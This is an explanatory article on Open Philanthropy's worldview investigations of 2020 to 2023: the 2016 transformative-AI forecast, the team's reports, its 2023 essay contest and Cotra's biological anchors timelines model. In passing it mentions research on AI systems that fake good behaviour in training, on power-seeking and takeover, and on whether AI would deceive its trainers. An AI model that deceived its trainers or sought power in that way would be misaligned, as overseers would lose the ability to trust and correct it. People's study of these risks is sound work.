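# Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations and the timing of its move toward AI, 2020–2023

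## Open Philanthropy and its view of AI before 2020

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation and one of the largest funders of work on the risks of artificial intelligence. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Between 2019 and 2023 its researchers wrote long public reports on when AI might transform the world, how quickly the change would come and how dangerous it would be. Open Philanthropy called this work "worldview investigations", meaning research that tests and documents a debatable belief on which its choice of causes depends. Over the same years it had to decide how much to spend on AI and how soon, and insiders and critics still disagree about how far the reports shaped those decisions.

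### From GiveWell to an independent grantmaker

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. Karnofsky (2017) recounts in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that GiveWell opened a research arm called GiveWell Labs in 2011, which could consider any giving opportunity in any sector, and that Tuna and Moskovitz became its partners. In August 2014 the partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) writes in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about the reasoning. At that stage the project was only a brand, and its staff still formally worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became a separate company on June 1, 2017.

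After separating from GiveWell, Open Philanthropy still depended on Tuna and Moskovitz for most of its money. The new company employed researchers and recommended grants, and Good Ventures or a similar charitable vehicle funded those grants. Tuna and Moskovitz sat on its five-person board with Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger. In November 2019 the organisation announced a partnership with another donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, worth about $5 million a year at first. Karnofsky reports in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that it recommended more than $200 million in grants that year. Berger (2025) reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that other funders supplied only about 15% of the money in 2024, even after a deliberate effort to recruit them. Coefficient Giving (2025) says that it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion,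 and that the couple intend to spend nearly all their wealth within their lifetimes.

Open Philanthropy chooses causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts) and tractability (how much further progress such money could buy). Unlike GiveWell, which looked for proven programmes, Open Philanthropy accepted thin evidence and contestable judgments where the possible gain was large enough. Karnofsky called this "hits-based giving". The approach matters for AI because it allows a low-probability event to justify a large commitment.

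### Two portfolios, each with its own bar

The three criteria do not settle how to compare causes as different as malaria, factory farming and AI. In a January 2018 update on how it meant to divide its capital, Open Philanthropy described a hypothetical case in which campaigns against battery cages improve 1,000 chicken-years of life per dollar, while a good global health charity needs $500 to improve one human year by an equivalent amount. If a chicken's year counts for 0.5% of a human's, the cage campaigns deliver the equivalent of five human years per dollar, which makes them 2,500 times as good. The entire budget would then go to the cage campaigns because of a contestable guess about the moral weight of chickens. Concern for future generations has the same effect on a larger scale, because so many people might one day live.

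Open Philanthropy split the money into "buckets", each with its own values and its own way of judging grants. It expected to recommend at least half of all available capital for "long-termist" giving, which aims to improve the long-run future, and about 10% for straightforward, GiveWell-style charity. It said the funders of Good Ventures would decide the final split.

By June 2021 Open Philanthropy had divided its work into two portfolios, each with its own chief executive, as Karnofsky describes in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*. He ran the longtermist portfolio, later renamed Global Catastrophic Risks, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and efforts to increase the number of people working to protect the long-run future, including the effective altruism community. Berger ran the other, which covered global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice. Previously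 called "near-termist", it was renamed Global Health and Wellbeing because the old label suggested indifference to future generations. Berger's teams could expect recognisable results within about ten years, but Karnofsky conceded that some premises of the longtermist work would probably not become clear for decades. Grant results could not test those premises in time to be useful, so any test had to come from research.

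The split into buckets also changed the funding bar, the lowest value for money at which a funder still approves a grant. *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving* (Beasley, 2022) describes such thresholds as popular among technology donors who follow effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had earlier used a single benchmark, which it called the "last dollar". It would make a grant if the grant looked better than the last dollar its donors would ever give, and otherwise keep the money. Under the 2018 plan, each bucket had its own benchmark. A funding bar affects when money is spent as well as which grants are made, since money not granted this year remains available for later years. Open Philanthropy's plan for 2018, quoted in its *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, left open whether to expand near-termist budgets or hold money in reserve for long-termist work.

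### The 2016 forecast

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI predates these budget rules. According to Berger, it has supported AI safety work since 2015. In an early "shallow investigation", *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its staff wrote that people might plausibly build systems this century that could do many or even all human cognitive tasks. In May 2016, Karnofsky gave a numerical estimate for a much nearer date.

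The event he tried to forecast was "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed test with three ways to pass it:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
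- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its total wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

The definition is deliberately looser than that of "artificial general intelligence", a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. A system that did nothing except speed up science enormously would count.

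Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered this estimate moderately robust, and he was highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1%. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least a 10% chance by 2036.

Karnofsky's statement sets only a minimum probability for arrival by one date, which is less than a full AI timeline. Forecasters commonly use that term for a probability distribution over the year in which transformative AI (or AI able to do nearly all human cognitive work) arrives. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that it will have arrived. If the chance were the same every year, 10% over 20 years would put the median about 130 years away, near 2150. Someone who expected progress to accelerate could accept the same 10% and have a median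 of 2050. Karnofsky himself thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century off. A later report could therefore move the median by decades without changing the claim on which the 2016 commitment was based.

Karnofsky's evidence was mixed. He thought the most useful survey available was one in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked leading AI researchers when machines would be able to carry out most human professions. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance of this by 2024, while the average year given for a 10% chance was 2034. Karnofsky put limited weight on these results because he suspected that people had answered off the cuff.

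Trends in computing power helped even less. Karnofsky considered when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain and concluded that they might already have done so, but this showed little about what AI could do with the hardware. Later forecasts relied far more on computation. They count how many FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer, it takes to train an AI model. The totals are so large and uncertain that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^27 FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than 10^24 FLOP.

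Karnofsky was persuaded most by a long series of conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei (now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They could draw on recent successes in AI. The best error rate in a standard image-recognition contest had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human, and the AlphaGo program had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. The three advisers and three other early-career researchers listed "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that AI had not yet reproduced. The list was not obviously long, several items might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's estimates suggested at least a 10% chance within 20 years.

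Outsiders could not check this view. Karnofsky acknowledged that it rested on many undocumented conversations, that the advisers were close friends, and that he did not expect the post to convince many readers. He also recognised the risk of an echo chamber and sought out sceptics. By the time he published, he had requested conversations with 35 AI researchers outside his circle and held 25, though a few prominent people he expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk.

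Still, the 10% reflected more than Karnofsky's reluctance to say zero. He had earlier argued against "Pascal's mugging", the argument that people must act on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome even when they can't examine that chance. He thought this case was different because the investigation could have come out the other way. His estimate would have been lower if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had been more pessimistic about AI progress. For comparison, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

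### The argument built on 10%

Karnofsky made the case for acting on the forecast in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He expected AI to do good on the whole but worried that it could cause a global catastrophe in two ways. People might misuse a very powerful technology, or a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways that its makers neither intended nor noticed in testing. He thought the best outcomes of Open Philanthropy's work on American policy might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He judged the stakes of transformative AI to be qualitatively higher, even after discounting them because there was only a 10% chance that it would matter within 20 years.

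The cause also looked neglected. Few organisations worked on these risks, and the one private funder of comparable size, Elon Musk, had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory.

Karnofsky's main doubt had long been about tractability. He used to think that the methods behind transformative AI would differ so much from current ones that early safety research would be useless. Besides supporting the importance of the cause, the 10% forecast weakened this objection, because AI that arrives within 20 years is more likely to resemble the AI researchers can already study. Conversations about specific technical problems had also reduced his doubt. And 20 years was "urgent" by a philanthropist's standards, since new research fields take a long time to grow.

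Karnofsky wrote that without this forecast, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority. In 2016 he mainly committed senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, and he warned that large grants might be a long way off because few projects were ready to receive them. Annual spending is therefore a poor measure of how seriously Open Philanthropy took AI in its first years.

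Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of AI, believes that Open Philanthropy let badly reasoned, overlong timelines control its funding. In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong. One reply cited Karnofsky's remark as a sign that the grantmaking aimed at scenarios in which AI arrives within 20 years. The remark does show that AI's rank among Open Philanthropy's causes depended on such scenarios, but not which grants were chosen because of them or whether a higher probability would have brought more money. Yudkowsky had rejected this sort of defence in advance, arguing that conceding a 10% chance is itself a way of telling people not to hurry.

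### What was left for the reports to change

Open Philanthropy committed itself to AI in 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2019, its research team had three unfinished draft reports on whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades. Karnofsky had claimed nearly the same thing in 2016, so the reports were meant to test a view that the organisation already held and had acted on. He wrote that he would count it a major benefit if the work changed the organisation's mind, and there is no reason to doubt him, but a finding that only confirmed his 10% estimate would have given nobody a reason to change a budget.

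In the review of 2019, Karnofsky called the worldview investigations crucial for dividing capital between long-termist and near-termist giving, and for setting priorities within the long-termist share. But budgets could also change because a leader or programme officer had changed their mind, with or without a report. Karnofsky wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to put "major weight" on the views of these individuals. When he left in 2024, Open Philanthropy credited him with changing his mind and leading it to give global catastrophic risks much more weight.

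A funder that comes to expect transformative AI sooner might give AI a larger share of its capital. It might instead lower its bar for grants and spend the same share sooner, or keep its AI budget unchanged but fund different work, such as projects expected to produce results in five years rather than twenty. Each response would appear differently in the record. Did the reports change how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI, when it spent it, or what it spent it on?

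## How the worldview investigations team worked

Open Philanthropy announced its worldview investigations work in its plans for 2019. The work was to be a major priority for five full-time researchers it had just hired through a year-long recruitment drive. They were to write up the arguments for and against each belief they studied, so that outsiders could criticise the reasoning. The plan's example was the belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. Nick Beckstead led the work at first. Joe Carlsmith, who had trained in philosophy and joined full-time at the beginning of 2019, later took over.

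Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls an early meeting about the purpose of the reports. They were meant to let a thoughtful reader who trusted neither the staff nor their advisers follow Open Philanthropy's view of AI, and then either accept it or point out the mistake. The team modeled them on GiveWell's public write-ups on charities that distribute bednets against malaria. The researchers knew that most people would never read such reports in depth, but others could at least check parts of them, which nobody could do with the 2016 forecast.

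Karnofsky considered this work crucial for long-termist budgets and priorities but expected it to help less with ranking near-termist causes. He thought that task needed "a fundamentally different kind of team", which Berger was building.

### Why the team narrowed to one question

The researchers started on several questions about the risks of AI. As they realised how long each would take, they dropped all but the question behind the 2016 forecast, which was whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades.

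Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the main report on timelines, explained to AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, why timelines mattered for grants. She said the important threshold was a plausible case, with a probability in the tens of percent, for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If Open Philanthropy accepted that case, it would put more money into AI relative to other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), and more into existential risks relative to its other causes. It could also make more specific AI grants, because it would have a good chance of knowing which institutions would build the technology and what kinds of model they would train. Documenting the case would also help persuade people it wanted to bring into the field.

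Cotra's interviewer asked what would have happened if the researchers had found a plausible case only for 40 to 80 years ahead. She thought this would have changed the organisation's priorities more. It would have turned to slower investments, such as work with high school students, long-term influence on political parties and broad education in rationality. It would also have talked much less about AI, because today's machine learning researchers would no longer be the people to reach.

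Open Philanthropy was already betting on the 10-to-20-year case, so only a negative result would have forced it to change direction. The reports' influence is therefore hard to see in the grants record, where a funder that has confirmed its bet can look much like one that ignored the research.

### From draft to publication

Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy researcher who ran the 2018 recruitment drive, later wrote a guide to this work, *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022). In it, he describes a worldview investigation as a fairly thorough attempt to give a tentative numerical answer to a big strategic question, or to examine something that should noticeably shift the answer.

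Typically, one analyst took on a report. The analyst broke the question into parts that evidence could help answer, then learned enough of several academic fields to use their results. Nobody could become an expert in all of them, so the analyst also spent a lot of time getting feedback from specialists. Muehlhauser advises researchers to estimate a bottom-line number right away, even a poorly justified one, and to show people "early, scrappy drafts" before polishing them. A report could be finished for internal use well before it was ready to publish.

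Staff wrote the main reports, although the plan for 2019 had allowed for contractors or grantees to write some of them. Outsiders mostly advised and reviewed. Economists reviewed the report on explosive growth, for example, and its author, Tom Davidson, published his exchanges with some of the sceptics. Outsiders had a larger part in some later work. Rose Hadshar worked with Davidson and Lukas Finnveden on the danger of AI-enabled coups, and they eventually published that work through another research organisation, Forethought.

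Publishing a report did not make it official policy. In *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, Open Philanthropy says it has no "institutional view" on AI and that its programme staff often disagree. A published probability is therefore good evidence of its author's beliefs, but weaker evidence of what the people setting budgets believed.

Much of the demand for in-house research came from Karnofsky. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs an interview podcast, that he had driven a lot of her work. She thought that under different leaders, Open Philanthropy would probably have funded an outside group, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, to do it. She worked at Open Philanthropy for more than six years before she made a grant, and after Karnofsky left in 2024, she found that the leadership was less interested in such research. In early 2021, she said that, apart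 from a manager or a small set of decision makers, colleagues often read each other's reports less than the writers hoped. This was discouraging for the writers, although a report could still influence grants if those few readers controlled the money.

Muehlhauser's 2017 report on consciousness and moral patienthood (the question of which beings matter morally for their own sake) is an earlier example of how this kind of research could change grants. It ran to about 485 pages and, by his account, helped Open Philanthropy decide to expand its animal welfare grants to fish.

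### What slowed the work

Karnofsky had expected the investigations to be difficult, but at the end of 2019 he reported that they had been much harder than he expected. The questions drew on several fields but did not fit the methods of any of them, and analysts constantly had to decide which sub-questions to study thoroughly.

Cotra originally planned a simpler evaluation of arguments from Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Complications turned it into a much longer project, and she recalled the same thing happening with the other timelines reports. Her team had no convention for deciding when to stop, like the standard for a publishable result that academics learn from colleagues. Still, she did not regret most of the extra research.

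Muehlhauser counted about 355,000 words, or 1,185 pages, in five reports on timelines and economic growth, not including their blog posts and spreadsheets. He defended this length, arguing that one-off papers of under 100 pages rarely settle enough to improve strategy and that more useful analyses often take one to five years of full-time work. A reader objected that researchers could publish short pieces one at a time, let others criticise them, and write the long synthesis only once they knew which ideas held up. Muehlhauser agreed that progress could come in small pieces, but thought this almost never worked unless the same author or team wrote them all and carried the background knowledge from one to the next. The reader's method would have exposed the team's assumptions to criticism sooner, which matters because the reports were meant to guide funding while they were still being written.

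Staffing was the other constraint. Davidson was the only new hire for this work in 2019, and Karnofsky called it "a very hard area to hire for". According to Muehlhauser, candidates had to turn vague questions into structured arguments, quickly learn subjects such as economic growth theory, and leave interesting side issues alone when these were unlikely to change the answer. But the shortage was also partly a choice. The large trial programme of 2018 had proved harder to run than expected, Open Philanthropy decided not to repeat it in 2019, and hiring was not a major focus for 2020 either.

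The original target was to have fairly thorough write-ups on one or two important beliefs by 2020, not necessarily ready for the public. The team had three drafts at the end of 2019, so it was not far behind, but all three concerned the same belief. After the first reports came out, the team also took on work for the near-termist side, including research on the economic value of a year of healthy life.

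### The agenda and the dates

Carlsmith remembers an early summary of the hypotheses under study: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." "Soon" referred to timelines and "fast" to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it. "Big" referred to the effect on economic growth and "bad" to the risk of catastrophe.

| Date | Work | Hypothesis | Status |
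|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Three drafts on the timing of transformative AI | Soon | Internal |
| 2020 | Carlsmith on brain computation | Soon | Published |
| 2020 | David Roodman on long-run growth | Big | Published |
| September 2020 | Cotra on biological anchors | Soon | Draft released to the public |
| 2021 | Davidson on semi-informative priors | Soon | Published |
| 2021 | Davidson on explosive growth | Big | Published |
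| 2021 | Carlsmith on power-seeking AI | Bad | Draft released to the public; shorter version in 2023 |
| 2022 | Cotra on AI takeover | Bad | Published |
| 2023 | Davidson on takeoff speeds | Fast | Published |
| 2023 | Carlsmith on AI systems that fake good behaviour in training | Bad | Published |

Publication dates can mislead anyone trying to match reports to budgets, because a budget decision made before a report was published might still have followed from its contents. Karnofsky and his colleagues had late drafts on timelines before any of these reports went public. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky also mentions "a number of reports" on the subject, of which only three were publicly available. Publication dates are less of a problem for the work on risk and takeoff, because the team had set aside its other AI questions in 2019 to concentrate on timing.

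### The four supporting reports

In his 2020 report, Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain if someone already knew the right software. Cotra explained the central estimate to AXRP. Signals pass between brain cells at connections called synapses, each of which fires about once a second, and each firing does work comparable to one to ten FLOP. Across the whole brain this comes to around 10^15 FLOP per second. Processing inside the cells might add more, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much work as a synapse to account for most of the total. Carlsmith examined many other places where computation might occur, consulted experts, and found most of them implausible, though the usual objection is that so impressive an organ must do computation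 nobody has yet counted. The estimate remains uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude. Cotra used it as an input to her timelines report, but the power needed to run a brain-like program can't by itself be used to estimate how hard it would be to find that program.

Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was not officially on the team, studied economic history. Using estimates of the world's total output over roughly 12,000 years, he fitted a growth model that included random shocks. Growth has sped up greatly over that time, and a common explanation is a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. In the simplest version of the model, output Y grows according to dY/dt = aY^(1+B). If B is zero, output grows at a constant percentage rate. If B is above zero, the percentage rate rises as the economy gets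 larger, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date was 2047. The result shows that the long historical record gives little support for assuming that steady growth is permanent, though the date is not a literal forecast, since infinite output is impossible. Sceptics distrust the ancient data and point out that growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2% for more than a century.

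Davidson deliberately left the technical details of AI out of his report on semi-informative priors. A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at the detailed evidence, and Davidson wanted one for artificial general intelligence based on how other technologies had developed. If the chance of success was 1 in 300 in 1956, the first year of AI research, a standard rule for learning from repeated failure lowers the yearly chance to 1 in 364 after 64 failed years. The chance of success over the next 16 years is then about 4%. Davidson also accounted for rapid growth in researchers and computing power, which means that a recent year contains more attempts than an early one. His central estimate was 8% by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. This is close to the 10% that Karnofsky had reached by talking to AI specialists, and it suggests that such a figure does not need extraordinary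 evidence. But the result depends heavily on the starting probability, and history offers only loose guidance in choosing one.

In his other 2021 report, Davidson examined whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900. He found it plausible that the rate could be ten times as high by 2100 if AI could replace people in most jobs. Machines could then restart the old feedback loop, because a larger economy could build more artificial workers, which would enlarge it again. Cotra's timelines work depended on such growth being possible, because she had defined transformative AI as AI that makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

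Cotra told 80,000 Hours that economists who doubt this argument point out that electricity, television and computers all arrived without a visible jump in the growth rate, and that they expect unforeseen bottlenecks to hold AI back too. She said those who expect faster growth reply that particular bottlenecks may rule out the most extreme rates but give no reason for a ceiling at 2%, or even 10%. Cotra leans toward faster growth herself and could not fully explain why people who know each other's arguments still disagree so widely.

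### Reaching a wider audience

Few people were going to read 1,185 pages, and Karnofsky wrote the popular version himself, as the *Most Important Century* series on his personal blog, Cold Takes, in 2021. He argued that this century could be the most important in human history because advanced AI could dramatically speed up science and technology and lead to a deeply unfamiliar future. He drew much of the argument from the team's research, and Cotra contributed a guest post on why modern AI systems could be hard to align with human intentions. Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* lists interviews about the series with Ezra Klein of the New York Times and with the 80,000 Hours podcast. The series made the worldview easier to find and challenge, though readers got the conclusions from the person who had set the research agenda.

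Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to challenge those conclusions in March 2023. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 for six essays that could influence staff views on timelines and risk. They presented the contest as the successor to one run by the defunct Future Fund, a grantmaker that had depended on the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Entrants could address either of two questions:

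- How likely is artificial general intelligence by January 1, 2043?
- If it arrives by 2070, how likely is an existential catastrophe because humans lose control of it?

Open Philanthropy staff judged the entries. When a reader raised a worry about groupthink, Schukraft said he shared it. He expected most entrants to have the same basic worldview as the staff, and he feared that judges might miss a good point from someone who wrote and reasoned differently. He and his colleagues had considered outside judges but decided against them.

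The contest drew 135 submissions. Schukraft reported two first prizes of $50,000 in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one for arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for disputing the use of human evolution as evidence that AI systems will suddenly outgrow their safety training. Among the other winners, David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would deceive their trainers by default, and Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

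Schukraft gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament on existential risk, which he called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research.

Readers asked whether the contest had changed anyone's mind. Schukraft replied that he would not interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even for the staff who served as judges. He said it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the staff, because the contest had sought the best challenges to the staff's views.

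## The biological anchors forecast of AI timelines

Cotra's 2020 draft was the team's main forecast of AI timelines, and people outside Open Philanthropy are still arguing about it. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, roughly between the releases of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and posted the draft on the forum LessWrong in September. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked people not to spread the draft's graphs on social media. Many of her inputs were still changing, and the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

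In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) took the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. She used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model" with the algorithms of 2020. A transformative model is a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once people ran many copies of it. She then asked when an AI project could afford that much computation.

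Computation is easier to count than the quality of data or ideas, and a lack of it seemed to have held AI back. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the draft, researchers had proposed many of the successful methods decades earlier, but the methods became competitive only once there was enough computing power to run them.

### How much computation training would take

For four of her six estimates, Cotra used the same formula:

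Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. Carlsmith had put the brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra allowed ten times as much, because the AI designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a neural network learns. Judging by the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she expected about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
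- K × P^α is the number of training examples. Experiments on existing models suggested an α of about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.
- H is the "effective horizon length", or how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

If the horizon is 32 subjective seconds and the model needs 22 trillion examples, the formula gives 10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. That is roughly 20 million times the 3 × 10^23 or so FLOP used to train GPT-3.

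Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback immediately. A customer service model might need feedback over a whole phone call, but she expected a much shorter horizon, since most of what it has to learn is how to write sensible English. The horizon could be much longer for the ability to master a complicated new skill over several months, which people have because evolution selected for it over whole lifetimes. If an AI system could acquire this ability only by practising it directly, each training example would take months of simulated experience.

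Developers might get around this by splitting long tasks into short ones or using human feedback, and skills learned over minutes might carry over to tasks that last for days. Cotra tried a simple model in which a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to slightly longer ones, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She began the project leaning toward long horizons and ended it very uncertain.

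### The six anchors

Cotra therefore divided the brain-sized neural network into three hypotheses with different horizons, and added three others that used biology differently. Each of the six hypotheses is a probability distribution spanning several orders of magnitude, and the table gives the medians.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's activity from birth to about age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
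| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
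| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the total is 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. Human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones, so Cotra raised the figure to 10^27. She then corrected all the anchors because nobody had yet built a transformative model. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, and companies would gladly have spent more if doing so had been enough to build one. She ruled out values below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to 10^28.

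For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each had roughly the computing power of a nematode worm. Together they performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over a billion years. By this measure, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolution, and AlphaStar should have been no more capable than a tiny jellyfish. Cotra took this as a sign that engineers can develop capable systems with far less computation than evolution used. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough, and thought someone else could reasonably say 75%.

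Cotra doubted the genome anchor because it seemed to underestimate the cost of learning. If it were right, researchers could have trained a model the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games for about $2.25 million, but several attempts at this kind of learning had failed.

Cotra set the weights by judgment. She treated the long-horizon network as the "naive" default because it assumes no shortcuts, and gave an 80% chance that it or something requiring less compute would work, though she could see how another person might say one third. The cumulative weight, starting from the anchor that requires the least compute, passes 50% within the medium-horizon range, so 3 × 10^34 FLOP is a fair single figure for the requirement.

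### When a developer could afford it

Epoch AI describes the three trends that Cotra used to project what a developer could buy:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold fall.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She took this ceiling from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

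A project's "effective compute" is the computation it can buy multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. To get the probability for a given year, the model calculates the share of each anchor's distribution that lies below the effective compute affordable in that year, multiplies each share by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results.

If the limits on progress are ignored, a $100 billion training run in 2050 would buy about 4 × 10^31 FLOP. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and twelve halvings of the price over 30 years raise this to about 4 × 10^20. If better algorithms also halve the compute required every two and a half years, the run is equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This covers most of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome distributions, which together have a weight of 35%, and over half of the medium-horizon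 distribution. The total probability that the run has enough compute is around 50%.

The full model gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and about 78% by 2100, passing 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded these figures to a final estimate of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She also published aggressive and conservative versions, with medians of 2040 and 2090.

These dates estimate when someone could afford the training run, which may differ from when transformative AI arrives. Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of early arrival, because regulation or other bottlenecks might intervene. She thought it understated the chance of arrival late in the century, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

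### A simplified example

A simplified version of the forecast assumes a single compute requirement and constant growth. The medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it closes that gap in 11 ÷ log10(g) years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, starting from 2020 |
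|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 28 | 2048 |
| 3.6 times | 20 | 2040 |
| 10.7 times | 11 | 2031 |

The first rate is roughly the product of Cotra's trends for the years after 2025. The other two come from a later comparison of what forecasters assumed for the early 2020s with what happened. Growth in the real model slows down, so no single rate describes it. Spending can't double every two years for long once it has reached 1% of GDP, and prices and algorithms also have limits.

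The compute requirement is also a distribution, and shifting it changes the forecast date as much as faster growth does. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches the lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and the short-horizon anchor's 10^31 FLOP in about 2034. People who agree on every trend can still differ by more than a decade on the date because they assume different requirements.

### Yudkowsky's attack on the method

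In December 2021, Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which rejected the whole approach. The essay is a dialogue in which earlier forecasters make the same mistake. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) retold the dispute for a wider audience in *Biological Anchors*. In the dialogue, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy points out that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have given a date around 2050. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky is unpersuaded. He expects that when AI is only two years away, someone will publish a biological estimate that puts it 30 years away, and he thinks that estimate will be no more informative than the current ones.

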